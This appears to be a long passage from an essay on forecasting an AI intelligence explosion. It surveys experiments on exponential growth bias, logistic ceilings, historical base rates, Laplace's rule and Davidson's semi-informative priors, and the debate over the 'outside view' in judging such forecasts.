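Many people by default have a low credence in an intelligence explosion because such rapid change feels absurd. Experiments give them a reason to distrust that feeling. People who judge by intuition usually far underestimate quantities that grow exponentially, meaning by the same percentage in every period. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias.

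A quantity that doubles every seven months goes through 48/7, or almost seven, doublings in four years, so it grows $2^{48/7}$-fold, or about 116-fold. Someone who sees it rise from 1 to 2 in the first seven months, and assumes it will add another 1 every seven months, would expect it to grow only about 8-fold in those four years. The mistake is easy to miss early on, because after fourteen months the correct figure is 4 and theirs is 3.

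### Continuing a series of numbers

Wagenaar and Sagaria published the first experiment on the bias in 1975. In this line of research, participants saw five numbers, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and continued the series by intuition. Each of these numbers is roughly 2.7 times the one before, so five steps later the series reaches 22,026. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summarise the 1975 results with a formula. If the true series is $y=e^{bx}$, people answer as if it were

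$$y=(\alpha e^{\beta b})^x$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects a general willingness to name large numbers, and $\beta$ is the share of the growth exponent that people take into account. Both would equal 1 if people judged perfectly. For most participants, $\beta$ was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and only 0.04 when they saw a graph. If $\alpha$ is 1, they would estimate about 400 from the numbers and 180 from the graph, when the correct answer is 22,026.

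More data doesn't help people extrapolate exponential growth. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, showed 128 psychology students the same growth as three, five or seven numbers. For one series, the correct answer was about 8,100, but the formula they fitted to the students' answers implies typical guesses of roughly 780 from three numbers, 440 from five and 320 from seven. People seem to look at the differences between neighbouring numbers, which shrink when the numbers lie closer together. The students who saw three numbers were more willing to name a large number but no more sensitive to growth.

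Reversing the series does help. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students falling series, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, which reaches 3 after five more steps. Among those who predicted the final value, the median $\beta$ rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter answered correctly. Part of the improvement may arise because a falling series can't go below zero, which leaves less room for error. Still, anyone can apply the method to AI by asking how little computing power a fixed task will need, instead of how much more capable AI will be.

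### Savings, debts and overconfidence

Stango and Zinman (2009) tested whether the bias is related to household finances, using a question about interest rates from American surveys of 1977 and 1983. Households with larger errors on the question had more short-term debt relative to income, lower savings rates and lower net worth. This is only a correlation. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, point out that the result depends on a single question, that respondents weren't paid for accurate answers, and that they could also get it wrong by misjudging typical interest rates.

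Levy and Tasoff instead paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers to ten questions about investments. They modelled each person's perception as a mixture of compound and simple interest. If a quantity grows at rate $i$ for $T$ periods, a person with accuracy $a$ expects one unit to become

$$(1+ai)^T+(1-a)iT$$

An accuracy of 1 means compounding correctly, and 0 means ignoring compounding. About a third of the participants scored 0 and 96% scored below 1, even though they took part online and could use a calculator or ask a friend. Scores did not correlate with age or education, and a graph meant to correct the bias had no effect. Even a person with an accuracy of 0.5 would expect growth of only about 20-fold in the seven-month example, a sixth of the correct figure.

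People who knew about this weakness could look for help. Levy and Tasoff (2017), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, offered 96 students up to $25 for an accurate answer and asked how much they would pay to see the correct answer. Students without help earned $11.33 on average, so seeing the correct answer was worth at least $13.67 to them, but they offered only $5.70 on average. By this measure 86% were overconfident, and the least accurate students tended to be the most overconfident. Students also offered an average of $4.59 for a spreadsheet, which did not significantly improve their answers. Such tools can disappoint because, as Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) explain in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, a calculator prevents arithmetic errors but can't help someone who misunderstands the problem.

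### The Covid-19 experiments

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of the bias, run with Americans in March 2020 while coronavirus cases were growing exponentially. In one study, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the past five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

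The other two studies tested ways to correct the bias. In one, a three-sentence warning made guesses about recent cases more accurate and increased support for social distancing. But the warning also included the doubling time of three days, which the control group wasn't given, so the improvement may have come from that information. The other study is more convincing because all participants were given the doubling time. Those who estimated the cases 15 days ahead in five steps of three days gave final estimates 173% higher than those who made a single guess.

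Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested the wording of the question on 459 students in Switzerland. The students read about a country with 974 infections. Some read that infections grew by 26% a day and others that infections doubled every three days, which is the same rate.

| Question and correct answer | "Grows by 26% per day" | "Doubles every 3 days" |
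|---|---|---|
| How many infections after 30 days? (about 1 million) | Median 15,000; 90% underestimated growth | Median 256,000; 67% underestimated growth |
| How long until 1 million infections? (30 days) | Median 30 days; 42% underestimated growth | Median 30 days; 21% underestimated growth |

Giving people doubling times helps them judge exponential growth, and asking them for a date helps even more. The result also held for slower growth, which matters because people might guess 30 days anyway as a round number. When the correct answer was 80 days, the median guess was 90 days when people were given the growth rate and 80 when they were given the doubling time.

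In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) report that most of the students guessed too low even though they knew about the bias. Of those who estimated infections from the growth rate, 83% expected most other participants to guess too low, as did 91% of those who used the doubling time.

### Expertise and graphs

Mathematical knowledge seems to help more than education in general. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people extended trends on scatterplots. They extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy. Those who knew more mathematics made smaller errors. But *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* (2022), the protocol for a systematic review, cites earlier findings of the bias even among people with advanced mathematical education.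 None of these experiments tested AI researchers, who work with growth curves every day and may do better.

Graphs can help or harm people's judgments of exponential growth, depending on the scale. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. Ciccione and colleagues found that people made smaller errors on logarithmic scales. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants underestimated growth most when they saw a linear scale and data from an advanced stage of an epidemic.

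*Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023) found that logarithmic scales improved predictions, but participants misread the small marks between the labelled values and had trouble describing the data. When they estimated the size of the growth, they guessed too low on the linear scale and too high on the logarithmic one. Charts of AI progress often use logarithmic scales, so some of their readers may be overestimating growth instead of making the usual error of underestimating it.

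### From the bias to a credence

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew that the quantity was compounding, because they had chosen the rule or could look up the number of infections. The results describe how people judge compounding growth and provide no evidence that AI progress compounds or will keep compounding until 2030. Anyone who argues that an intelligence explosion is more likely than it feels because people underestimate exponential growth is assuming that AI progress will compound, which needs a separate argument.

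However, the bias can show that a feeling someone had counted as evidence should not count. If fast compounding feels absurd to most people whether or not it is happening, that feeling is no reason to lower a credence from 2% to 1%. The bias is also no reason to raise the credence above 2%.

A higher credence requires evidence about AI itself. Suppose someone extends AI's recent gains in a straight line, and so gives it only a 30% chance of taking over most research in time for an explosion before 2030. They then find good evidence that those gains compound, and raise the 30% to 50%. With the middle values from the earlier table for the other premises, their credence in the explosion rises from 3.4% to 5.6%.

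The credence in the premise about feedback should stay the same, because an explosion requires doublings to come faster, while steady exponential growth has a constant doubling time. If AI's abilities doubled every seven months in 2020–2024 and still do in 2029, the pace hasn't changed and the forecast resolves as "no".

### Mistaking the start of an S-curve for endless growth

People who have learned to take exponential growth seriously can make the opposite mistake and assume it will continue for too long. During March 2020, recorded infections in the United States rose from a few dozen to 200,000. If they had kept doubling every three days, they would have exceeded the country's population about 32 days later. Lammers and colleagues taught people a better method, thinking in doublings, but it could work only while infections kept doubling.

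Growth that begins exponentially and then levels off follows an S-shaped curve. Ord gives the standard equation for one, known as logistic growth. If $A$ is the current level, $k$ the initial growth rate and $K$ the ceiling, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=kA-\frac{kA^2}{K}=kA\left(1-\frac{A}{K}\right)$$

The growth rate is therefore lower than $k$ by the fraction $A/K$. When $A$ is 5, a ceiling of 100 lowers it by 5%, while a ceiling of 10,000 lowers it by 0.05%. Each curve in the table starts at 1 and would double every seven months if there were no ceiling.

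| Time | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| 4 years | 116 | 115 | 54 |
| 8 years | 13,440 | 5,734 | 99 |

The three curves differ by about 4% after 16 months, which is less than the error in many measurements of AI progress, but after eight years the highest is more than a hundred times the lowest.

Estimating the ceiling from early data produces enormous errors. Suppose the ceiling is 100 and a forecaster knows $k$ exactly but can measure the slowdown only to within five percentage points. When $A$ is 5, the true slowdown is 5%, so the forecaster could measure anything from 0% to 10% and would put the ceiling anywhere from 50 to infinity. With the same measurement error, the range doesn't narrow to about 91 to 111 until $A$ reaches 50, halfway to the ceiling.

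Measuring no slowdown is therefore weak evidence against a nearby ceiling. If measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five percentage points, a measurement showing no slowdown at $A=5$ is only about 1.6 times as likely with a ceiling of 10,000 as with a ceiling of 100. Someone who thought the two ceilings equally likely should raise their credence in the higher one from 50% to about 62%.

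Forecasters can learn so little from the curve that they have to ask what might cause a ceiling. Ord lists several possibilities. Silicon chips may fall far short of what physics allows, and neural networks far short of the best possible algorithms. Training data may lack the information needed for certain skills, especially knowledge people can't put into words. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and would be unable to predict some chaotic systems. Any of these limits could stop an explosion well below the greatest possible intelligence.

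A ceiling on ability rules out an explosion only if it is close, so the objection that every exponential eventually ends is weak without an estimate of where this one will end. If ability doubled every seven months during the baseline period, three years of progress would be a 35-fold improvement. A ceiling at 20 times the level at which the acceleration begins would make the forecast false, but one at 10,000 times that level would make almost no difference.

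### When "exponential" depends on the scale

Recall Ord's chess programs, whose progress is linear in Elo points but exponential in their odds of winning. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. Imagine a program that gains 100 points a year against an opponent who never improves. Ignoring draws, its record would look like this:

| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Games won |
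|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 6 | 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The percentage of games won, meanwhile, appears to be reaching a ceiling, though all three columns describe the same games.

A careless choice of scale can make steady progress look like an explosion. Suppose a forecaster uses the first four years as the baseline for "three years of progress in one". In Elo, the average pace is 100 points a year, so the threshold is a gain of 300 points. In odds, the average increase is 2.25 a year, so the threshold is a rise from 10 to 1 to 16.75 to 1. But that rise is only 90 Elo points, which the program gains in less than a year without speeding up. To avoid this, the forecaster has to extend the trend in the form it takes on the chosen scale, which is a straight line for Elo and an exponential for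 odds.

Another of Ord's examples is the average time a system works before making a mistake. If mistakes are equally likely at every moment, doubling this time from 10 hours to 20 and then to 40 raises the chance of finishing a one-hour task without a mistake from 90% to 95% and then to 98%. An infinite average time would mean only that the system was 100% reliable on that kind of task. Ord considers METR's time horizon, a widely used measure based on how long a task AI systems can complete, somewhat similar. A system with an infinite time horizon could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, which the tasks don't test.

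Asking when AI will first do some specific thing avoids much of this trouble, because the answer doesn't depend on the scale. If a program first beats a particular champion in 2030, that date is the same whether people measure its strength in Elo points or odds. Schonger and Sele's participants also answered this kind of question best.

### Checking your own intuition

It helps to work out the doublings on paper, one step at a time, before deciding whether the result feels plausible, and then to recalculate with a slightly different doubling time. Over four years, growth is 256-fold if the doubling time is six months, 116-fold if it is seven, and 64-fold if it is eight. A conclusion that holds at 116 but not at 64 depends on knowing the doubling time to within a month, so it calls for better evidence about the doubling time.

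The next step is to identify what would stop the growth and count the doublings left before it does. For example, a company that uses 1% of its chips to run AI researchers can double that share fewer than seven times before it is using all of them. At one doubling every seven months, that would take just under four years. More AI research would then require more chips or more efficient software. If it's unclear how far away the limit is, it is better to divide credence among several possible limits than to choose the one that best fits the data so far.

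Finally, readers can plot the same data on a linear and a logarithmic scale. If an explosion looks absurd on one and inevitable on the other, their feeling comes from how the data are drawn. They can also ask when the quantity will reach a hundred times today's level, instead of how far it will get. With a doubling time of seven months, the answer is a little under four years if nothing slows the growth first.

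## Base rates from history and the choice of reference class

Someone who can't tell from a growth curve whether AI progress will accelerate or level off can ask how often comparable events have happened before. People who appeal to the fallibility of arguments also need this base rate, because they have to justify the credence they fall back on. The rate depends mostly on which past events count as comparable. The reference classes people have proposed for an intelligence explosion imply probabilities from almost zero to more than 10% per decade.

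### How reference-class forecasting works

In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They take an inside view, basing predictions on their plans and the scenarios they imagine. Someone who takes an outside view, also called reference-class forecasting, sets these details aside and uses "the statistics of a class of cases chosen to be similar".

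Forecasting from base rates works well when there are many precedents. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked when they had finished similar tasks in the past, they answered "1 day before deadline", so they knew the base rate but had not used it.

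The details can still matter once the forecaster has a starting point. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman gives the example of guessing a woman's height from the average for women in her city, then adjusting the guess on learning that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team. He also recalls a colleague who made a very accurate forecast for their joint project by comparing their team with similar ones. Kahneman calls that accuracy a fluke, and claims only that a properly chosen class indicates "where the ballpark is".

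Planners of large construction projects routinely use the method. According to *The outside view*, demand for rail projects is typically overestimated by 51%, and planners have used a database of past projects to adjust the cost estimates for Edinburgh's tram and London's Crossrail. *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that the American Planning Association recommended the method in 2005 for non-routine projects, but only as a supplement to traditional methods.

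The best evidence that base rates help forecasters comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, summarises the results. Five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions, mostly about geopolitical events between a month and a year away. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and gave some of them, chosen at random, a course of less than an hour on base rates, probability and common biases. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that the course improved accuracy by 6 to 11%. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened.

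The course taught several skills at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of base rates. But trained forecasters also reported which of the course's principles they had used, and only the use of comparison classes had a significant positive correlation with accuracy. Kokotajlo worries that questions with a good reference class may be easier to forecast. The results also may not hold over longer periods, since in Tetlock's earlier study of political and economic forecasts, experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. The tournament is a good reason to look for base rates, but it didn't test their use on unprecedented events a decade away.

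### Failed prophecies and predictions about AI

A commenter on the forum LessWrong put the intelligence explosion in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil". According to Yudkowsky, the commenter gave this class a 0% success rate and concluded that people should dismiss the idea out of hand. Even if the idea belongs in that class, zero is too low, because no finite run of failures proves that the next prophecy will fail. If a thousand had failed, a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next one comes true would be about one in a thousand.

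This class groups cases by what people believed, although they had very different grounds for believing it. A sect that expects the end of the world because of a sacred text has different grounds from an engineer who extrapolates a measured trend. The class also leaves out transformations that nobody prophesied, such as farming and industry. It therefore measures how reliable prophets are, but hardly measures how often the world changes. It gives people a reason to put little weight on the mere fact that others believe in an intelligence explosion, but they still have to examine the arguments.

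Past predictions about AI are a narrower reference class. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The experts disagreed considerably, and the most common prediction, among experts and non-experts alike, was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from the non-experts'. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

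If people say that AI is twenty years away whether or not it is, their prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's credence, just as a thermometer that always shows 20 degrees isn't evidence that it's warm or cold. The record of past predictions is a reason to discount similar ones, but it isn't evidence of how often technologies transform themselves.

### Changes in the growth of the world economy

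Economic history contains a few accelerations large enough to resemble an explosion. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson divides the past two million years into periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. He adds the growth of animal brains as an earlier period for comparison.

| Growth mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Number of doublings |
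|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | 16 |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 |

The model dates industry so late because it treats the industrial revolution as a very gradual transition, in which the new kind of growth overtakes the old only around 2020. Each mode grew roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as its predecessor. If the next mode does the same, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

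The model is much less informative about the date. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. A comparison with animal brains gives 2072, and other versions of the calculation give dates from 1963 to 2162. Hanson also tested the model on data that ended in 1900. The estimate of industry's doubling time barely changed, but the date at which industry would dominate moved from 2020 to about 2060.

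The base rate from this history differs by a factor of about 20 depending on whether we measure time in years or in doublings of the economy. There have been two transitions, to farming and to industry, in the last 10,000 years or so. If every year is equally likely to bring one, the chance in the next ten years is about 0.2%. But transitions may depend on how much the economy has grown rather than on how many years have passed. The table shows two transitions in about 26 doublings, or one per 13 doublings. World output last doubled between 2000 and 2019, so at that pace the next decade would see about half a doubling, which gives about a 4% chance of a transition.

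Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, does without separate modes and fits a single accelerating curve, with random shocks, to world output since 10,000 BC. In simplified form, if $y$ is world output,

$$\text{growth rate of }y = s\,y^{B}$$

where $s$ is a constant and the data give a value of about 0.55 for $B$. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling takes only two-thirds as long. The doubling times add up to a finite total, and output reaches infinity in a median year of 2047. Roodman accepts that this contradicts the laws of physics. On one reading that Roodman offers, the result is a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest.

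Economic growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, explains the earlier acceleration by a feedback loop in which more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. The loop broke after about 1880, when richer societies began to have fewer children. The historical data are also poor. In the online discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had modelled such a feedback loop conceded that fancy mathematics may offer no more insight here than "hand-wavy verbal debate".

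An intelligence explosion could happen without a new growth mode, because AI research could speed up greatly while factories and building sites hold back the rest of the economy. Hanson's doubling time of weeks is also far more extreme than three years of AI progress in one year, so the base rate for new growth modes may understate the probability of the milder outcome.

### Sudden jumps in technology

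Individual technologies provide more cases than the world economy does. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated substantially in 2020) examined 38 technological trends for sudden jumps equal to at least a century of progress at the trend's previous rate. Nuclear weapons, for instance, produced a jump of about seven thousand years in the energy released per weight of explosive. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large jump that was also a clear break with the past. Such jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.001 per trend per year, or 1% per decade.

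The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so they regard their figures as a loose upper bound. Others have still debated whether 32% is too low. In the discussion of *A prior for technological discontinuities*, someone who had worked on the investigation compared its cases with another writer's list of technologies. Three of the seven clear candidates, or about 42%, had large jumps. But many of the seven were broad categories, such as robotics, that contain many separate technologies. If most of those never jumped, the rate for a single technology must be much lower.

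The number of jumps also depends on how one extends the earlier trend. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships made eleven jumps of more than ten years' progress when measured against a linear or exponential trend, but none when measured against an accelerating curve like Roodman's.

The forecast of three years' progress in one year describes a faster pace, which needn't involve a sudden jump of a century's progress. AI Impacts also recorded some changes of pace. Around 1987, the yearly gain in the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees. Records for airspeed and land speed also began to rise more than three times as fast after particular aircraft and jet-propelled cars appeared. So at least three of the 38 trends more than tripled their pace at some point. However, computer chess had no jump of more than ten years' progress between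 1984 and 2018, and neither did image recognition when AlexNet, a neural network, won the field's main competition in 2012.

Technologies that help build their own successors more closely resemble the feedback loop in an intelligence explosion. Machine tools make better machine tools, and engineers use computers to design faster computers. Yet under Moore's law chips improved at a steady pace, not an accelerating one. No agreed list of such technologies exists, and any list would be short. People also remained essential to the research in every case, whereas an intelligence explosion would begin when research no longer needed them.

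### Laplace's rule

AI research began at Dartmouth College in 1956, and 70 years of work have not produced an intelligence explosion. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for records of this kind when he asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies the rule to AI.

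Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After $n$ trials without a success, the chance that the next one succeeds is then $1/(n+2)$. The effect is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If each year of AI research is a trial, the chance of an explosion in the next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. For the next ten years, one multiplies the chances that each year passes without an explosion and subtracts the result from 1:

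$$1-\frac{71}{72}\times\frac{72}{73}\times\cdots\times\frac{80}{81}=1-\frac{71}{81}=\frac{10}{81}\approx 12\%$$

The rule requires no opinion about AI, which makes it look objective, but it gives the first trial a 50% chance of success. Someone using it in 1956 would have put the chance of success within ten years at 91%, or at 99% if they had counted months instead of years. The same starting assumption raises the later estimates too. By now it makes little difference whether one counts years or months, since 840 months without an explosion give 12.5% for the next 120. Davidson nevertheless regards the early predictions as a sign that something is wrong with the rule.

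The answer changes much more if each trial is a year of one researcher's work instead of a calendar year. Suppose that AI's research workforce has always grown by 11% a year, roughly the recent growth rate of published AI papers, and continues to do so. The next ten years will then contain about 1.8 times as much research as the whole history of the field, and Laplace's rule gives a 65% chance of an explosion in that time. If a trial is instead a 1% increase in total research to date, the chance is 12.5% again, because every year contains the same number of trials. Davidson prefers to count percentage increases, partly because ideas get harder to find as a field grows.

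Trials can also be defined by growth in computing power instead of by years. By Davidson's figures, the computing power behind the largest AI system grew by a factor of nearly $10^{18}$ between 1956 and 2020. Davidson considered further growth by 2036 of about 2,000-fold if the largest training run cost $100 million, and 2-million-fold if it cost $100 billion. If each 1% increase is a trial, Laplace's rule gives a 16% chance of success by 2036 in the $100 million scenario and 26% in the $100 billion scenario, compared with 20% when each year is a trial.

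### Semi-informative priors

Davidson's repair is to replace Laplace's 50% with a more realistic chance of success on the first trial. If that chance is $1/N$ and the record still includes one imaginary success, then after $n$ failures the chance of success within the next $m$ trials is

$$\frac{m}{N+n+m-1}$$

Laplace's rule is the special case in which $N$ is 2. Davidson prefers a value of 300, which implies even odds of success within the first 299 years of work. The table applies both values to the next ten years, with different start dates for serious effort.

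| Start of the record | Laplace's rule ($N=2$) | Davidson's value ($N=300$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1800, industrial revolution | 4.2% | 1.9% |
| 1956, Dartmouth | 12% | 2.6% |
| 2000, computing power comparable to a brain becomes affordable | 27% | 3.0% |

The starting date matters much less in the last column. Someone who never expected quick success learns little from failure, so 70 years without an explosion lower their estimate for the next year only from 1/300 to 1/370. Under Laplace's rule, the same 70 years lower the estimate from 1/2 to 1/72. The objection that people have been trying since 1956 is therefore strong only against those who expected success soon after they started.

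Davidson calls the result semi-informative because choosing $N$ requires reference classes. Davidson considers the most relevant class to be ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Eleven successes took a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out failures, so the estimated chance of success in the first year ranges from an optimistic 1/50 to a conservative 1/300. Technologies that transform work and society are rare enough to suggest a value below 1/130. Mathematicians have solved about one in 170 of the notable open conjectures each year, but this figure is less relevant, though based on better data. If scientists are currently trying to build ten transformative technologies, giving each a high value would also be overconfident, because it would predict an implausible number of revolutions in the coming decade. Davidson calls all these arguments fairly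 weak and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

In the online discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson accepted that researchers' optimism before Dartmouth is some reason to use a higher value, but not one as high as 50%. Even the best examples of quick, dramatic progress had taken more than 50 years on average.

Davidson was forecasting artificial general intelligence, meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. Counting trials in years gave a central estimate of 4% for its arrival by 2036. Counting them in terms of researchers gave 8%, and in terms of computing power 15%, because both were growing unusually fast. A weighted average of these approaches, with 10% set aside for the possibility that such AI can never exist, gave about 8%, within a range of 1 to 18%. These figures bear on whether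 AI will take over AI research. To get a credence in an intelligence explosion, we still have to multiply by the chance that an explosion would follow.

The method excludes, by design, evidence about how close AI has come to the goal. That made sense for a prior, but Davidson warned in 2021 that it probably made the near-term figures too high, because AI systems were then far from general. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, which suggests that leaving out this evidence now makes those figures too low. Anyone who uses a semi-informative prior today has to update it on that evidence using Bayes' rule.

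### The dispute over the "outside view"

Every event belongs to many classes, and their base rates can differ widely. A forty-year-old who smokes and runs marathons belongs to three groups with three different death rates. Deciding which rate to use is the reference-class problem. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it arises for every leading interpretation of probability, so treating a probability as a degree of belief doesn't avoid it. Narrowing the class doesn't solve it either, because a class that matches an unprecedented event in every respect has no past members.

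The problem leads to what Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis" in debates about AI. The LessWrong commenter compares an intelligence explosion to failed prophecies, while Hanson compares it to farming and industry. Yudkowsky could compare it to the origin of life and the beginning of human design, both of which would have proved wrong anyone who expected things to go on as before. Whatever happens, one of them will be able to say afterwards that their class was the right one.

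Yudkowsky's more serious charge is that people appeal to the outside view to end a discussion. Stopping at the base rate is reasonable for the students' essays, because there are many past essays and a new one is as similar to them as they are to each other. Three or four growth modes spread over half a billion years don't meet either condition, and the experiments on essays don't show that anyone should ignore other arguments about AI. Yudkowsky would rather list the past events without their labels, consider how much we can learn from them, and make vague predictions by reasoning about causes.

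Hanson replied in the comments that pointing out which arguments tend to be weak doesn't end a conversation. He argued that inside and outside views differ by degree, and that the important question is how well grounded a person's abstractions are. "Intelligence" and "self-improving" are abstractions too, and Hanson asked about the track record of people who had reasoned with them. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson doesn't usually try to halt discussion. Yudkowsky's objection succeeds against anyone who treats a base rate as the final answer, but it is less damaging to someone who uses one as a starting point, since causal reasoning about an explosion has no track record either.

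In 2019 Kokotajlo recommended using the outside view far more, but two years later, in *Taboo "Outside View"*, proposed that people stop using the phrase. They had begun to apply it to extrapolated trends, deference to experts, priors taken from intuition, and the feeling that something sounds too much like science fiction. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, and that in the rest people were relying on the good reputation of a method they weren't following. Kokotajlo also objected to the claim that forecasters must take the outside view of an AI takeoff because nobody has seen one, pointing out that base rates would be more useful if there had been many takeoffs.

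A critical review posted below Kokotajlo's essay called the proposal too absolute, since people also misuse words like "truth" and "capitalism", and recommended asking speakers what they mean. Another commenter still found the phrase useful for describing reasoning from patterns rather than mechanisms, but agreed that applying it to Hanson's growth modes made the argument sound stronger than it was. Whatever the method is called, a forecaster who names the reference class and counts its members lets others check both the choice of class and the count.

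Defenders of base rates can also reply that good forecasters have to choose a reference class for every question and still do well. In his 2019 summary, Kokotajlo noted that people often dismiss historical averages because a situation seems unprecedented, and are then proved wrong. Superforecasters often combine several classes instead of looking for the one correct class. But their success may not carry over to a single event. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that making many predictions at once helps mitigate the problem, and that purely statistical tools can't solve it for an individual case.

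### Choosing and mixing classes

Forecasters can apply Davidson's procedure for choosing the first-trial probability to the whole question. They list the reference classes that seem relevant, estimate a rate from each, weight each class by its relevance, and combine the rates. Writing down the list and the weights before working out any rates is safer. Yudkowsky suspects that people in such debates search for a class that supports a conclusion they have already reached, which is harder to do before they know the rates. Each weight should come with a sentence on how the class resembles an intelligence explosion and how it differs, so that a critic can dispute the comparison instead of the result.

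If the weights express how likely each class is to be the right guide, the credence is the weighted average of the classes' base rates. Suppose a sceptical forecaster gives 0.4 to beliefs in a new world, because the idea of an explosion sounds like one, and 0.4 to changes in growth and jumps in technology, because some of those were real accelerations. The remaining 0.2 goes to the record of AI research, which concerns the right technology but contains no successes. For changes in growth and jumps in technology, the forecaster uses a rate of 2% per decade, between the 0.2% and 4% from Hanson's growth modes.

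| Reference class | Weight | Chance in the next ten years | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs in a new world | 0.4 | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| Changes in growth and jumps in technology | 0.4 | 2% | 0.80% |
| AI research since 1956, by Laplace's rule | 0.2 | 12% | 2.40% |
| **Mixture** | **1.0** | | **3.24%** |

About three-quarters of the total comes from Laplace's rule, although it has the smallest weight. The highest rate tends to dominate a mixture like this, so it deserves the closest scrutiny. Here, that rate depends on the implausible 50% for the first year. Replacing Laplace's 12% with Davidson's 2.6% lowers the mixture to about 1.4%.

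The weights should also reflect how well each class fits the past, and Davidson adjusts them for this. In 1956, Laplace's rule would have given a 1 in 71 chance that the next 70 years would pass without success. A rate of 2% per decade would have given 87%, and a rate of 0.1% per decade more than 99%. If the sceptic chose the weights by similarity alone, Bayes' rule cuts the weight on Laplace's rule from 20% to about 0.4%, and the mixture's probability falls to 1.0%.

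These figures are for ten years. The statement about 2030 leaves only about three years, for which the sceptic's original mixture gives 1.1%. Someone who distrusts every argument about AI and relies on history alone could defend a credence of about that size. A credence of 10% by 2030 would need support from evidence about AI itself.

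## Arguments from a single analogy

Few historical cases look anything like an intelligence explosion, and some people find all the available reference classes too loose. They reason from a single case, such as the step from ape to human, the nuclear chain reaction or the recent progress of AI in mathematics. One case can't supply a base rate, so the argument has to rest on what caused the outcome in that case and whether the same cause is present in AI research.

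### What makes an analogy strong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form of an argument from analogy: two cases are alike in certain known respects, and one has a further feature, so the other probably has it too. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid used this form to argue that other planets may be inhabited, because like Earth they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

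Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an argument from analogy. John Stuart Mill proposed that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, there is a 90% chance that they share any further one. But nobody can say how many properties a planet has, and the tally of similarities and differences will depend on whether an advocate or a critic compiles it. An extra similarity can even weaken the argument. Mars today is frozen, like the Antarctic lakes where microbes live, but it was a more promising home for life when it was warmer, because cold hinders life.

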